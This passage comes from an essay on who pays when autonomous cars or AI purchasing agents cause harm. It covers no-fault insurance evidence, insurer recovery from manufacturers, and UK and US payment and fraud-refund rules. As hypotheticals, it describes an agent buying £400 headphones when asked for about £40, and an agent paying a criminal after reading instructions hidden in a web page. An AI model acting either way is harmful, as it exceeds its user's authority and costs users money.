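| UK, car driving itself | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | That the car was driving itself and caused the accident |
| UK, driver assistance | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | That the driver was careless |
| EU directive, claim against the manufacturer | Up to $1,000,000, as national law on pain and suffering allows | Nothing under the directive | A defect, the damage and the link between them |
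| New Zealand | $440,000 and perhaps a lump sum | The same | An injury from an accident |

The $430,000 in Florida is $330,000 from the manufacturer plus $100,000 from the driver. The $440,000 in New Zealand is the full cost of treatment plus 80% of lost earnings. It ignores the unpaid first week and the maximum on earnings payments. The totals are almost equal, but New Zealand's payments start within weeks and don't depend on a trial.

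Joint and several liability and the EU directive protect the pedestrian when the driver has no money, but only after a successful claim against the manufacturer. Unlimited compulsory insurance works better here, and it isn't specific to AI. An EU victim can also claim against the driver's compulsory insurance, which would usually be quicker. The Florida outcome is weak as much because of low insurance coverage as because of the fault percentages.

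### Whether paying without fault weakens care

The main objection to these schemes is that people take less care if they don't have to pay for the harm they cause. Car insurance offers a test of this, because about a third of US states adopted some form of no-fault insurance in the 1970s. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries up to a limit, and the driver can sue whoever was at fault only if the injuries are serious enough.

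In *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2001), J. David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss compared fatal accident rates across all US states from 1982 to 1994. States with particular traffic problems may have been more likely to adopt no-fault, which could bias a simple comparison, so they also modelled which states adopted it. They found significantly higher fatal accident rates under no-fault.

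Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied a longer period, 1970 to 1998, so they could follow the same states before and after changes in the law. They estimated that limits on liability raised traffic deaths by roughly 6 to 10%, depending on the version of the analysis. In a state with 1,000 road deaths a year, that would be 60 to 100 more.

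David Loughran (2001) found no such effect in a RAND study, *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents in the United States*. He compared the change in accident rates in states that adopted no-fault with the change in states that kept ordinary liability. He found no statistically significant difference in fatal accidents, overall accidents or measures of careless driving.

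The studies are hard to reconcile because they draw on the same small set of events. Most of the no-fault states changed their laws within a few years of each other, around the time of the 1973 oil crisis and the national 55 mph speed limit, both of which also affected road deaths. A modest change in the statistical model can therefore change the result. It is also unclear how no-fault laws would have increased fatal accidents. They still allowed lawsuits over deaths, so a driver who killed someone faced much the same liability as before. Fatal accidents could have risen only if drivers who worried less about minor claims became more careless in general.

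New Zealand went much further by abolishing injury lawsuits, and Craig Brown's 1985 study found no sign that road deaths rose afterward. But New Zealand too had lowered its speed limits and restricted fuel sales around that time, so the comparison is weak. On this evidence, a rise of several percent in fatal accidents is possible but not established.

The true figure for drivers, whatever it is, may not apply to manufacturers. Even without having to pay damages, a careless driver risks death, prosecution and higher premiums. A manufacturer isn't in the car, and it weighs the cost of a safer design against regulation, its reputation and the damages it expects to pay. Removing damages therefore takes away a larger part of a manufacturer's reason to be careful than of a driver's.

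### Recovering the money afterwards

The objection applies in full only to schemes that abolish the claim against whoever caused the harm. The British act and joint and several liability postpone that claim. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 100,000 cars with a defect that would cost $60 per car to fix, or $6 million in total. Without the fix, the defect will injure 20 people at a cost of $500,000 each, or $10 million in total.

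If insurers pay the victims and recover the full $10 million from the manufacturer, the manufacturer saves $4 million by fixing the cars. If a public fund pays and can't recover anything, the manufacturer saves $6 million by not fixing them. Fixing the cars still saves the manufacturer money as long as it expects insurers to recover more than 60% of their payments.

Insurers are often better placed than victims to recover money from a manufacturer. Suppose an expert analysis of a car model's software costs $300,000. A single victim would have to risk the full amount on one claim, but an insurer with 30 claims involving that model would spend $10,000 per claim. The insurer also doesn't need to know what caused each crash. If it can tell from the records that the software contributed to about a third of them, it and the manufacturer can agree on a refund of a third of what the insurer paid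 out. That estimate has to be right only on average, and an average is much easier to establish than the cause of a single crash.

An insurer that has paid a victim may struggle to recover the money from the manufacturer. It may not bother with small claims, and it still needs the car's data, which is one reason mandatory event recorders matter even where victims are paid before fault is settled. In Britain, it also has to rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which predates this kind of software and may not cover over-the-air updates. If insurers can't recover the money, they raise premiums, and car owners end up paying for the manufacturer's defect. Higher premiums for a particular model would still give buyers a reason to choose a safer one.

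### When an agent makes a purchase its user didn't want

Money lost through software raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy headphones for about £40, and it buys a pair for £400. Payment rules in most countries depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, and lawmakers wrote them assuming that a payment came from either the customer or a thief.

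Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer can lose at most £35 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has the burden of proof, and a record of the card's use isn't necessarily enough to meet it. But a user who gave an AI agent their card details and told it to buy something has probably consented to the payment, even if not to the price.

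In the United States, Regulation E limits a customer's loss from unauthorised debit card and bank transfers to $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. This protection excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or login. Under the official commentary, if a relative or colleague exceeds the authority they were given, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer use the account. An AI agent that spends ten times the intended sum looks very similar, but Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so it isn't clear that the exclusion applies to a program.

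The shop also has a strong position, because nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a binding contract even if no human reviewed what it did.

Payment companies are trying to make authorisation easier to prove. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, has the user sign a digital "mandate" that records what the agent may buy and can include a maximum price. If the maximum is £50, the shop or the bank can reject a £400 order, whatever led the agent to place it. A mandate is therefore most useful before the purchase, as a spending limit. Afterwards, it can show that the agent exceeded its authority, but it doesn't determine who refunds the user.

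British and EU consumers can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the user, a child or an agent clicked "buy". The user may have to pay for the return, but that costs little compared with £400. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms for particular dates, travel tickets, fresh food or custom-made goods, so it excludes most of what an agent buys when arranging a holiday.

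### Refunding people who pressed the button themselves

The UK has tested protecting fraud victims regardless of who made the payment. In an authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, for example by posing as a builder whose account number has changed. The bank would have had to refund the money if the criminal had broken into the account and sent it, but because the victim sent it, a refund depended for years on a voluntary code and the bank's judgment.

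Since October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse fraud victims for transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim and in most cases within five business days. Banks don't have to wait for the police to find the criminal, and they may deduct up to £100. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close criminals' accounts and the sending bank a reason to question unusual payments.

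A bank can refuse to compensate a customer who took part in the fraud. It can also refuse if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning, unless the customer's vulnerability made them easier to deceive. The policy covers consumers, very small businesses and charities. It excludes card payments, transfers abroad and ordinary disputes with honest sellers.

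According to the regulator, victims got back about 86% of the money lost in the claims that the policy covered in its first three months. Many banks had predicted that customers would grow careless, and a large increase in careless payments should have produced more cases. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported about 8% fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although the total lost rose by about 12%. The average loss per case therefore grew, perhaps because criminals turned to investment scams. Banks also improved their checks during the same period, so the figures can't isolate how customers behaved, but they do count against the prediction that refunds would lead to many more claims.

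Under the rule, compensation depends on whether there was a fraud, rather than on whether the customer or a thief made the payment. That is a better test when an AI agent pays a criminal because of instructions hidden in a web page, but the policy's wording doesn't quite fit. It covers a customer who was deceived into paying, and here the criminal deceived the agent. The bank might say that the customer authorised the payment by setting up the agent, and that nobody deceived the customer. Regulators could prevent that by treating deception of a customer's agent as deception of the customer.

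A fraud rule can't help with the headphones, because the shop is honest and filled the order correctly. If banks had to refund every purchase that a user blamed on an agent, anyone who regretted buying something could make the same claim, and the bank would have to find out whether the user had wanted the item. The 14-day right to cancel avoids that inquiry because the buyer has to return the goods. A non-refundable hotel room can't be returned, so the user has to rely on a spending limit or an approval requirement set before the agent starts.
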